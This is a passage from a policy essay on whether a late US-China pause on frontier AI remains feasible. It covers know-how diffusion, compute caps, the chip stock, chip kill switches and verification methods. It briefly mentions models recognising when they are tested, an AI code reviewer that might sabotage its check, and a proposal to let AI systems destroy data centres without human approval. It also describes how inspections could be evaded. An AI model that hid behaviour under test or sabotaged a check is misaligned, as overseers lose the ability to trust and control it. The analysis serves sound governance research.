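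Know-how passes to followers in several ways, each transferring something different. Publication transfers methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 17 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 to their original papers. DeepSeek had developed only five of them, and even that may overstate its share, because developers tend to cite their own work. Papers leave out most failures, so readers learn little about what to avoid.

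People who change employers bring knowledge that papers omit: which experiments failed, which results to distrust, and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. A government can slow this spread with rules on secrecy and emigration, but it cannot remove what people already know.

A developer can copy a leading model's behaviour by training on its outputs, a method called distillation, without learning how the leader produced that behaviour. The follower gets much of the capability at a small fraction of the original cost, but only up to the level of the model it copies. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but doesn't help the developer with the largest models move past its own frontier.

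Rivals also learn from a successful model what is possible, and therefore where to spend their effort. A developer can prevent this only by hiding the model.

### Whether more countries would have to sign

As the compute needed for a given capability falls, more countries and companies can reach it. A country that can gather a tenth of the compute needed today would have enough in about two years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or in about seven months if it fell sixtyfold a year.

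Whether these countries must all sign depends on what Washington and Beijing are trying to prevent. If each mainly fears that the other will gain a decisive lead, a third country a year behind makes little difference, and two signatures may be enough. If they fear accidents or misuse, it matters much more how many countries have the capability, since a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon is as dangerous in the tenth country as in the first. Epoch AI suggests that novices might be able to afford to train such a model soon after leading developers first build one. An international agreement would then not be enough, however many countries signed, and each government would also have to police its own territory.

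A pause by the two leaders would slow the others, as the follower in Gan's model slows once the leader stops. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would double without access to American know-how, which suggests that the slowdown could be substantial. The two governments could therefore begin alone and bring in each additional country as it neared the ceiling. A late agreement would leave less time for this because more countries would already be close to the ceiling.

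### What a compute cap would do to research

The threshold example assumed that research continues as before, but researchers need compute to develop new methods, so a cap might also slow the fall in compute requirements. Barnett tested this on 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and earlier models in those families. For each innovation, he calculated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the total speed of the hardware, then counted how many innovations fell below a given cap.

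Even a cap as severe as the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100s per developer. Nine of them needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics that researchers could check without training a model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival states either.

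Caps may have more effect in future. Excluding the innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used in these experiments has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less compute than went into training frontier models in 2025. Barnett's figures also leave out unpublished failures, later tests at full scale and everything that closed companies keep secret, so they may understate how much a cap would block. But researchers short of compute would learn to use less.

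Algorithmic innovations differ in value, so a simple count of them is misleading. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes improvements that help at any scale from those that help only with a great deal of compute. In its tests on a small version of GPT-2, three improvements that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The paper attributes a 10- to 50-fold gain to the transformer at large scale, and estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99 percent of the total historical gain. If so, a compute cap that allowed half of the innovations could still block most of the progress.

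Barnett estimates that the transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips, so a limit of eight H100s would have permitted the invention. Finding out how useful it was took more compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher whose criticism Josephson discusses, argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

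If Josephson is right, a cap slows progress without stopping new ideas. During a long pause, researchers could publish promising methods that nobody was allowed to try at scale. A government that broke out of the pause could then test them all at once, and might catch up faster than its earlier progress would suggest.

### Whether know-how can be lost

Another part of the premise is that know-how cannot be taken back. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenge the same belief about the atomic bomb. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which exists only in practised skill and passes from one person to another. Riding a bicycle, for example, can't be learned from a manual. Explicit knowledge survives once enough copies exist, but skills fade without practice.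 If weapons design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent much of the bomb even if they had the drawings.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out the evidence at length, beginning with the laboratory at Los Alamos. The first plan, in 1942, called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, mostly because practical tasks such as casting explosives without bubbles turned out to be much harder than the physics. Decades later, American weapon designers said in interviews that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and found he couldn't.

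Countries that tried to copy the bomb also struggled. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. According to American officials, Pakistan received a proven Chinese design and needed several years to master it. The design work was easier than these times suggest, because each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium.

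Some evidence points the other way. The first nuclear tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded. In the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a credible bomb from unclassified material. They succeeded, though only on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later builders would know that a bomb is possible, could borrow skills from the nuclear power industry, and might find a cruder route that needs less expertise.

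Software preserves know-how better than nuclear weapons do. Two warheads built from the same drawings can differ because their makers use their own skill to fill gaps in the instructions. A model's files, however, can be copied exactly, and running the model takes far less skill than building it did. Algorithmic know-how therefore cannot be taken back once methods are published or model weights are released.

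The skill needed to train the next large model looks more like weapons design. Epoch AI's article quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Running large experiments teaches people to tell which ones will fail, as nuclear tests taught bomb designers, so a pause would take away some of their practice. But most of the experts would still be working after two or three years. If the agreement allowed companies to serve customers and do safety research, as Gan's model assumes, the staff would keep many of the same skills, much as work on nuclear power preserved skills that weapons designers use.

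Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that irreversible disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills and institutions. An AI pause that kept the companies, chips and research teams in place would do very little of this. It could slow the spread of know-how and delay new discoveries, but people would still know what they had learned during the race.

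AI systems that do research could make such skills last longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi regarded tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human expertise into machines. But if a model learns through practice to judge which experiments are worth running, its files preserve that judgement without anyone having to train a successor. Those files would also be easier to control than the memories of thousands of researchers. Governments that reached an agreement before the model spread could require its developer to lock it away or delete it. Once the files had been published or stolen, this would no longer work because others could have copies.

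## Money and hardware already committed to the race

Anyone who holds a model's files can copy them for almost nothing, but chips cost money, need buildings and electricity, and eventually wear out. The second premise of the foreclosure argument is that spending on this infrastructure makes restraint more expensive every year.

Past investment could make a later agreement harder in three ways. A government may not want to abandon something it has paid for, a party that cheated could use the existing hardware to break out faster, and a halt would cost owners and lenders expected revenue. The first is a poor reason to refuse a deal, but the other two are real obstacles.

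### What the money has bought

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent earlier. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

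Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The world had about 20.2 million of them at the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, in Tennessee, set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with 760,000. Colossus 2 has since taken the lead, with a projected 1.1 million. Another Meta site, Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million in 2028 if construction keeps to plan. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, an earlier record holder with 700,000, cost about $35 billion. China's sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

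AI chips stay in use after newer models overtake them in sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 Nvidia's newer B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. But the big cloud companies have generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore assumes that those chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years.

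### Why spent money should not bind a government

Suppose a site like New Carlisle would earn its owner $30 billion over the rest of its life if the race continued, and $22 billion under a treaty that allowed it only to serve customers. The treaty would cost the owner $8 billion whether the site had cost $35 billion or $5 billion to build, because the construction money is spent either way. Arguing that "we have spent too much to stop now" is therefore the sunk-cost fallacy.

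Past spending does change the costs that remain, however. In Gan's payoffs, 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains from a mutual pause is money it would otherwise spend on development, and a pause cannot save money already spent. Suppose a country has already paid 0.1 of that 0.6, and Gan's payoffs for racing and for cheating both include the full cost. Racing is then worth 1.1 instead of 1.0 and cheating 3.3 instead of 3.2, while pausing is still worth 2.5. The gain from pausing falls to 1.4, which supports at most 1.4 ÷ 27, or about 0.052, findings per month. Deterring a cheat now takes at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.4), or 0.452, divided by the response window. The two bounds meet at a critical window of 0.452 ÷ 0.052, or about 8.7 months instead of 6.89, and the pause holds until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If each country has already paid half of its development costs, the critical window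 is about 13.6 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start, so no pause can begin.

This supports foreclosure less strongly than it seems to, because most of the cost of a growing programme is still to come. If spending doubles every year, next year's bill is larger than all the earlier ones together. The effect should therefore be small while both sides expect years more of racing, and strongest near the end, when the last clusters they need are already built.

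### How the hardware speeds up a collapse

Signing a year late barely changes the follower's catch-up time under Gan's formulas. Extra hardware has more effect on how long both countries would have if an agreement collapsed and they raced from the capability at which they had stopped.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warns that if two countries pause a year away from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and keep adding chips for four years, they might be only a month away when the deal fails. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compute under Plan A grows about 100-fold in the first three years of the deal and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems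 rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. Gan's rule, under which quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, gives a smaller effect.

| Growth in compute during the deal | A year of racing shrinks to, at fivefold per tenfold | The same, under Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 15 days | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times | about 14 hours | about 4 days |

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so both columns are extrapolations from assumptions. Forethought points out that how much the extra speed matters depends on what would have happened anyway. If racing were 99 percent likely to cause extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk was only 10 percent, the new chips could create the danger the pause was meant to avoid.

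The same arithmetic applies to chips that companies install before a late deal, as long as the deal is meant to hold AI at a fixed capability. The effect of a delay then depends on how fast the number of installed chips is growing.

### How fast the stock grows and ages

If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's baseline, it quadruples every year. About three quarters of all capacity is then less than a year old, ignoring the few retired chips. Over a two-year delay, the stock grows to 16 times its original size.

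Epoch AI earlier estimated that total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but according to its *Data Insights*, capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the most recent year. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

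| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Share of stock under a year old | Effect of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (the example) | 6 months | 75 percent | 16 times |
| 3.3 times (since 2022) | 7 months | 70 percent | 11 times |
| 2.6 times (latest year) | 8.7 months | 62 percent | 7 times |

At the latest rate, a two-year delay would make a later race about 2.6 times faster under Gan's rule and nearly four times faster under the AI Futures Project's. These losses are serious but smaller than the example suggests.

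The example is about right for one use of chips, which is running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Newer chips handle this work much better than their basic arithmetic speed implies. If the next breakout consists mainly of running a very large number of AI researchers, two more years at this rate would multiply the relevant capacity by about 21.

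With growth this fast, a freeze on new chips would also quickly leave capacity well below what companies would otherwise have built. The existing stock would take much longer to shrink, because most chips would be nearly new when the freeze began. The next table assumes that capacity had been growing 2.6-fold a year before the freeze and that every chip lasts exactly five years.

| Years after the freeze | Share of the original stock still working | Stock compared with continued growth |
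|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 percent | 38 percent |
| 2 | 95 percent | 14 percent |
| 3 | 86 percent | 5 percent |
| 4 | 62 percent | 1 percent |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

A two-year pause would therefore end with nearly all of the original hardware intact. Real chips would not all fail at once, and owners who could not replace them would run them for longer, so some capacity would survive past the fifth year. Still, if two governments missed an early window and later agreed to stop making AI chips, most of the hardware they had built in the meantime, unlike the know-how, would wear out within a decade. They would also have to close or control the factories, because at the latest growth rate a year's production is about 60 percent of the whole stock.

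### Debts, contracts and expected revenue

The cost of stopping is the revenue the hardware would have earned. Debts and contracts mostly determine who bears that loss and how suddenly it arrives. For example, suppose a company borrows to build a data centre, expects to earn $6 billion a year after running costs, and owes its lenders $5 billion a year. If a treaty cuts its earnings to $4 billion, the data centre is still worth running and the country loses $2 billion a year, but the company cannot pay its debts and goes bankrupt. A subsidy of $1 billion a year would prevent this.

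Many such failures across the industry could damage banks and pension funds that had nothing to do with AI. Ending the construction boom would also reduce output directly, though by less than the 1.4 percent of GDP that Americans now spend on it, because the United States imports much of the hardware. These costs grow as more investors commit money, and they give people a reason to lobby against a halt. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth, so governments should not expect a shortage of money to slow the race.

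How much revenue AI companies would lose under an agreement depends on what it forbids. A full shutdown would eliminate almost all of it, while a limit on training would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan wanted a blanket ban on new models but was still willing to let companies offer those already in wide use.

Kokotajlo suggests a milder rule, under which leading developers would have to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training. He guesses that they now use about half for research, and that the rule would slow progress by perhaps 25 or 50 percent while making AI cheaper for customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so there seem to be enough buyers. Most of the world's AI compute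 probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so a limit on them alone would not affect many data centre owners.

But the chips that serve customers could also train a model. A developer that broke the 80/20 rule could put five times as much compute into research at once, which would make its research about 2.2 times faster under Gan's rule. An agreement that limits investors' losses therefore leaves more hardware available to a developer that cheats. A government that wants such an agreement has to accept less warning of a breach, unless it can tell very quickly when a data centre switches from serving customers to research.

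### What a large build-up makes easier

A data centre that uses as much power as a city is easier to find than a secret laboratory. Without any power to inspect sites, Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud companies held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so governments could control where new chips go.

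Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress. The remaining 1 percent grows with the total. One percent of the stock in March 2026 was about 200,000 H100 equivalents, twice the capacity of Colossus 1 when it was the largest site in the world. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project of that size would take many years to become dangerous. If it could reach superintelligence in two years, he says, the openly declared projects could do so in a few months without a treaty, which would make the case for a treaty even stronger.

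Smuggling makes the count less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with chip smuggling. The amount is less than a tenth of the cost of New Carlisle, but Kokotajlo worries that China's government may not know where smuggled chips are, and so could not prove its good faith even if it wanted a deal.

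A large stock also gives each side something to give up, as the naval powers gave up warships in 1922. If the United States has 16 units of compute for every one in China, it could scrap half and still lead by eight to one. Inspectors can watch a company dismantle a data centre, but a rival has to guess whether a promise not to build hides secret plans. This favours the side with more chips because it has more to offer, although it may also feel less need to offer anything.

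### Capacity that a rival can switch off

The two countries could agree, instead of scrapping chips, that anything they build after signing would be lost if the agreement collapses. Kokotajlo proposes doing this in two ways at once. Manufacturers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centres within easy reach of the other, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's sites, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo prefers this to missile strikes on data centres near Washington, which might start a world war. The host countries would get jobs and perhaps a share in the data centres.

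A government that destroyed its rival's chips would almost certainly lose its own, and Kokotajlo wants the loss to be that severe. If the loss were small, governments would be tempted to destroy chips in a quarrel over tariffs. He expects them to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomatic pressure, and to destroy compute only when they fear something worse than losing their own.

Forethought raises doubts about whether the switch would work in time. If the extra compute lets a race finish in days, inspectors would have to notice a violation within hours. A country that cheated could secretly disable the shutdown codes, send soldiers to defend its sites, and copy its best models elsewhere before the destruction began. A third power catching up would also complicate the arrangement. For example, if some European data centres were within Chinese reach and others within American reach, neither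 the United States nor China could destroy all of Europe's compute alone.

The harder problem is whether anyone would use the switch. Suppose a government would lose 10 percent of everything it values by destroying the data centres, and 50 percent if a rival won decisively. It should destroy them if it thinks the rival's chance of winning is above 20 percent. A few years later, its economy depends on AI and it would lose 30 percent by destroying them, so it should act only if that chance is above 60 percent. Kokotajlo agrees that the loss from destroying the data centres would keep growing, so the threat is least believable when the stock of new compute is largest.

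Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects retaliation if it attacks, but here, Forethought observes, fear of retaliation discourages the side that is supposed to punish a cheat. China has a further reason to hesitate under Plan A, which would let it build its compute up to more than half of America's by 2040. Destroying everything new would return it to about a tenth. Forethought adds that destroying data centres achieves little if the factories that make chips survive, and that a country relying on industrial robots would have to destroy those too.

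Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also leave an enormous decision to the technology the treaty is meant to control. Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how each side could destroy the other's compute but barely covers how the two would make decisions together. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might not act if a new president broke the deal and the danger seemed moderate, but he thinks the world would still have gained several years of slower progress.

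Forethought leans towards freezing hardware at first and letting methods improve slowly. Governments can allow more chips later, but they may find it almost impossible to destroy chips they have already built. The drawbacks are that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that extra compute may be a safer route to more capable AI, because developers can use it to run large models whose reasoning people can read.

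Neither approach undoes a late start. Kokotajlo's switches apply only to chips installed after the signing, and a freeze leaves existing chips in place. If the United States and China sign two years late and their hardware keeps growing at the latest rate, they will have about seven times as much left after a collapse of the deal as if they had signed on time. To get back to the earlier level, they would have to scrap about 85 percent of it or wait four or five years for it to wear out.

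## Verification methods that weaken and methods that improve

Governments can scrap, freeze or wait out hardware only if they know where it is and what it is doing. The third premise of the foreclosure argument is that racing makes this harder to find out. But verification involves several checks, and delay affects them differently. Inspectors can count chips, visit data centres, examine training records and question staff, and intelligence agencies can look for whatever a government has not declared. Some of these checks work now but will work less well later, while others need years of engineering before anyone can use them.

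### The checks in the MIRI draft

The limits in the earlier example come from MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring and permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The draft sets the ban low because nobody knows how large a run must be before the result is dangerous. When the draft was written in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have stopped anyone from training models like those the public could already download.

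The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At their rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. An owner who obeys the limit on chips could therefore break the limit on training only slowly. This protection weakens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year, after three years the same 16 chips could match the original two-year run in about four weeks.

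Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what all of them are doing. To check a chip's use, they would first need to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model for its users. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could replace many of the visits and allow owners a wider range of uses. Medium-sized training runs would be limited to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

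### Counting chips

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI requires it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, but chips come from a small number of factories.

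In one verification method, each government declares its chips, inspectors visit to count them, and security cameras show whether any leave. For new chips, the count begins at the factory. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments opened their data centres.

Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A but speaks only for himself, reports its estimates in Astral Codex Ten. The planners think the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, using the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace those outside the largest data centres. Each country would then move its chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors could enter.

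The remaining 1.5 percent would have been about 300,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour at rated speed. Whether that is tolerable depends on the agreement. Plan A lets both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability, so a hidden project becomes dangerous only if it catches up with the declared ones. The MIRI draft tries to keep everyone below a fixed limit, and it argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

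By that standard, delay hurts. If 1.5 percent of chips always escape and the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the hidden stock would reach about 2 million H100 equivalents after two years. The share that escapes would fall if the largest cloud companies kept buying a growing part of the world's chips, and rise if smuggling increased. Nobody has a reliable figure for smuggling. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* describes a dispute in which Nvidia flatly denies the problem, while people who claim to know its scale won't show how they know it.

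A chip that could prove its location would help settle such disputes, and the White House endorsed the idea in its 2025 action plan as a way to enforce export controls. The chip answers signals from servers in several places, and because no signal travels faster than light, its response time limits how far away it can be. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so Scher and Thiergart expect chips would first need better protection against tampering.

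Location checks would improve with time, but mainly for chips that manufacturers have not yet built. Owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary software, according to a MIRI paper. Governments can limit this problem by registering new chips without waiting for a treaty. If they began next year, unregistered chips would become a smaller part of the stock each year and eventually wear out. Each year of racing before registration begins adds that year's production to the chips that investigators have to trace afterwards.

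### Watching declared data centres

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre on their first visit, but a count doesn't show what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of every job, inspectors check that the entries are true, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft would make verification very demanding. A run of that size takes an H100 about 280,000 hours at its rated speed. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run could use as little as 0.4 percent of them. At a site with a million chips, it could use as little as 0.04 percent. Inspectors need greater precision as sites get bigger, unless governments also raise the limit.

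To check the register, inspectors can rerun a random sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. If a cheat has disguised forbidden work as 300 ordinary jobs, rerunning just 1 percent of all jobs gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. But the computer that reruns the jobs has to be given the owner's secrets, and both governments would have to trust it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

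Another approach makes forbidden training difficult instead of detecting it. During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model. Answering users' questions requires much less communication between groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within each group of, say, 128 chips and limit the speed of its connection to everything outside. An outside connection of 10 megabytes per second could carry millions of words of text every second, but it would take more than a day to send one full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, even at one byte per parameter. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any of the owner's code.

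This method will probably weaken with delay, because researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. That makes small clusters more useful for cheating, and Scher and Thiergart say inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. So far, the danger is limited. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and it still used specialised AI chips. The article also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could recruit in secret. The remaining risk is that a government links several hidden clusters of specialised AI chips.

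### Monitoring devices that nobody has finished

Most of the better tools for data centres are still in development. One is a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip. It can save samples of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. Its casing destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They said that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them.

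An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), reaches a similar estimate from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It projects that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install special-purpose hardware. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that the necessary monitoring technology will take one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations working on this technology, so he isn't a neutral judge.

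Progress has been modest. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that MIRI hosts, gives a first outline of a system that its author wants critics to attack on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a later stage. Researchers at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a minimum working product, in which the owner declares each job and the other side checks it with devices attached outside the chips and a small computing cluster that can send out very little data. The participants were still finishing the papers on the overall design.

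Estimates such as "one to two years" therefore refer to time spent on development, and waiting alone won't shorten them. After five years of racing, governments would have much better verification tools if somebody had paid engineers to develop them, but otherwise almost the same ones. Cheaper monitoring also lengthens the pause in Gan's model, so this spending could have a large return even if no agreement is in sight.

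Better devices could also solve the problem Coe and Vaynman identify, that inspectors learn too much. Scher and Thiergart note that governments can often let foreign inspectors walk through data centres instead of waiting for devices that reveal only whether the owner has kept the rules. This makes an early agreement possible in principle, but only between governments willing to let a rival into their most valuable facilities. If they are unwilling, the technology has to come first, and the window for a verified agreement has not opened yet.

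In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that any device would remove the need for trust. Supporters of Plan A call its checks "trustless", meaning that they work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that governments would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying jobs, and the bodies that settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He is right, but some checks require less trust than others. Inspectors who can test a sealed meter in their own laboratory rely less on the owner's honesty than those who have to accept the owner's records.

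### When progress comes from using models

The checks so far are mostly meant to detect large training runs, so they become less useful as developers find other ways to improve AI systems' abilities. The MIRI paper cites OpenAI's o-series, models that get better results by using more computing while they answer. A government could obey a training cap and still make such a model more capable by running it for longer.

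Post-training makes the boundary between training and inference less clear, because much of the computing is the model answering practice problems, just as it answers customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart focused on pre-training and warned that future agreements might have to cover post-training and inference instead. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for monitoring with ordinary hardware, argues that checking only totals, such as the FLOP in a training run or the division of compute between training and inference, would not stop covert development.

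Inspectors would then need to know what the models are producing. Companies already run classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, on the questions and answers passing through their systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper by Scher, discusses adding AI research to the forbidden uses. Scher expects companies could do this easily but would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifier covers every conversation. Users might also disguise their requests. Because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, inspectors would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster.

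If governments stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, they only need to monitor training. Once such a model exists, according to a MIRI paper, a later agreement must also control how models are used, which requires more intrusive checks on many more chips.

### Checking research

Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could verify compliance with research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft, without settling which research to ban. Of the 28 mechanisms he lists, eight target secret projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves likely to do sensitive work, five check how declared chips are used, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

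For declared organisations, the checks resemble those in other hazardous industries. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, keep records of experiments, and have several employees from different divisions certify that nobody is doing forbidden work. Certification is cheap but would not stop a competent cheat.

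Scher thinks automated review is more promising. An AI system would read an organisation's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would never see trade secrets. Programmers already use AI tools to find bugs, and better tools should make this review easier. But inspectors would have to be sure that the system reads all the relevant code, that nobody has tricked it, and that it is not sabotaging the check.

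Reviewing the code behind large training runs would also limit what a secret laboratory could achieve. Its staff might invent a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster, but to get the most out of it they would need a large, monitored cluster, where the new method would attract attention. Code review would not stop a cheat who also has a large hidden cluster. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model, but these are less advanced than code review and need more work.

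Inspectors could also test the models. If compute and methods are both frozen, an unexplained jump in ability suggests that somebody has broken the rules. The tests give only a hint, because researchers can't predict exactly how a given input, such as compute, will change a model's abilities. They may also become less reliable, because newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

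### Researchers, informants and intelligence agencies

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find a secret project, and governments could use both now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. That treaty also lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member's territory, although none has done so.

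Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, recruit agents, and follow payments for chips or new staff. Cold War treaties also relied on states' own satellites and sensors. AI development leaves less for these methods to detect than nuclear weapons do. Scher notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Many of the innovations Barnett studied could have been developed on eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

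People are therefore the best source of evidence, and at present there are few enough of them to monitor. Scher's rough estimates range from thousands, if governments count only the technical staff of leading companies, to tens of millions, if they include every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. A ban would also deter many of these people. He guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

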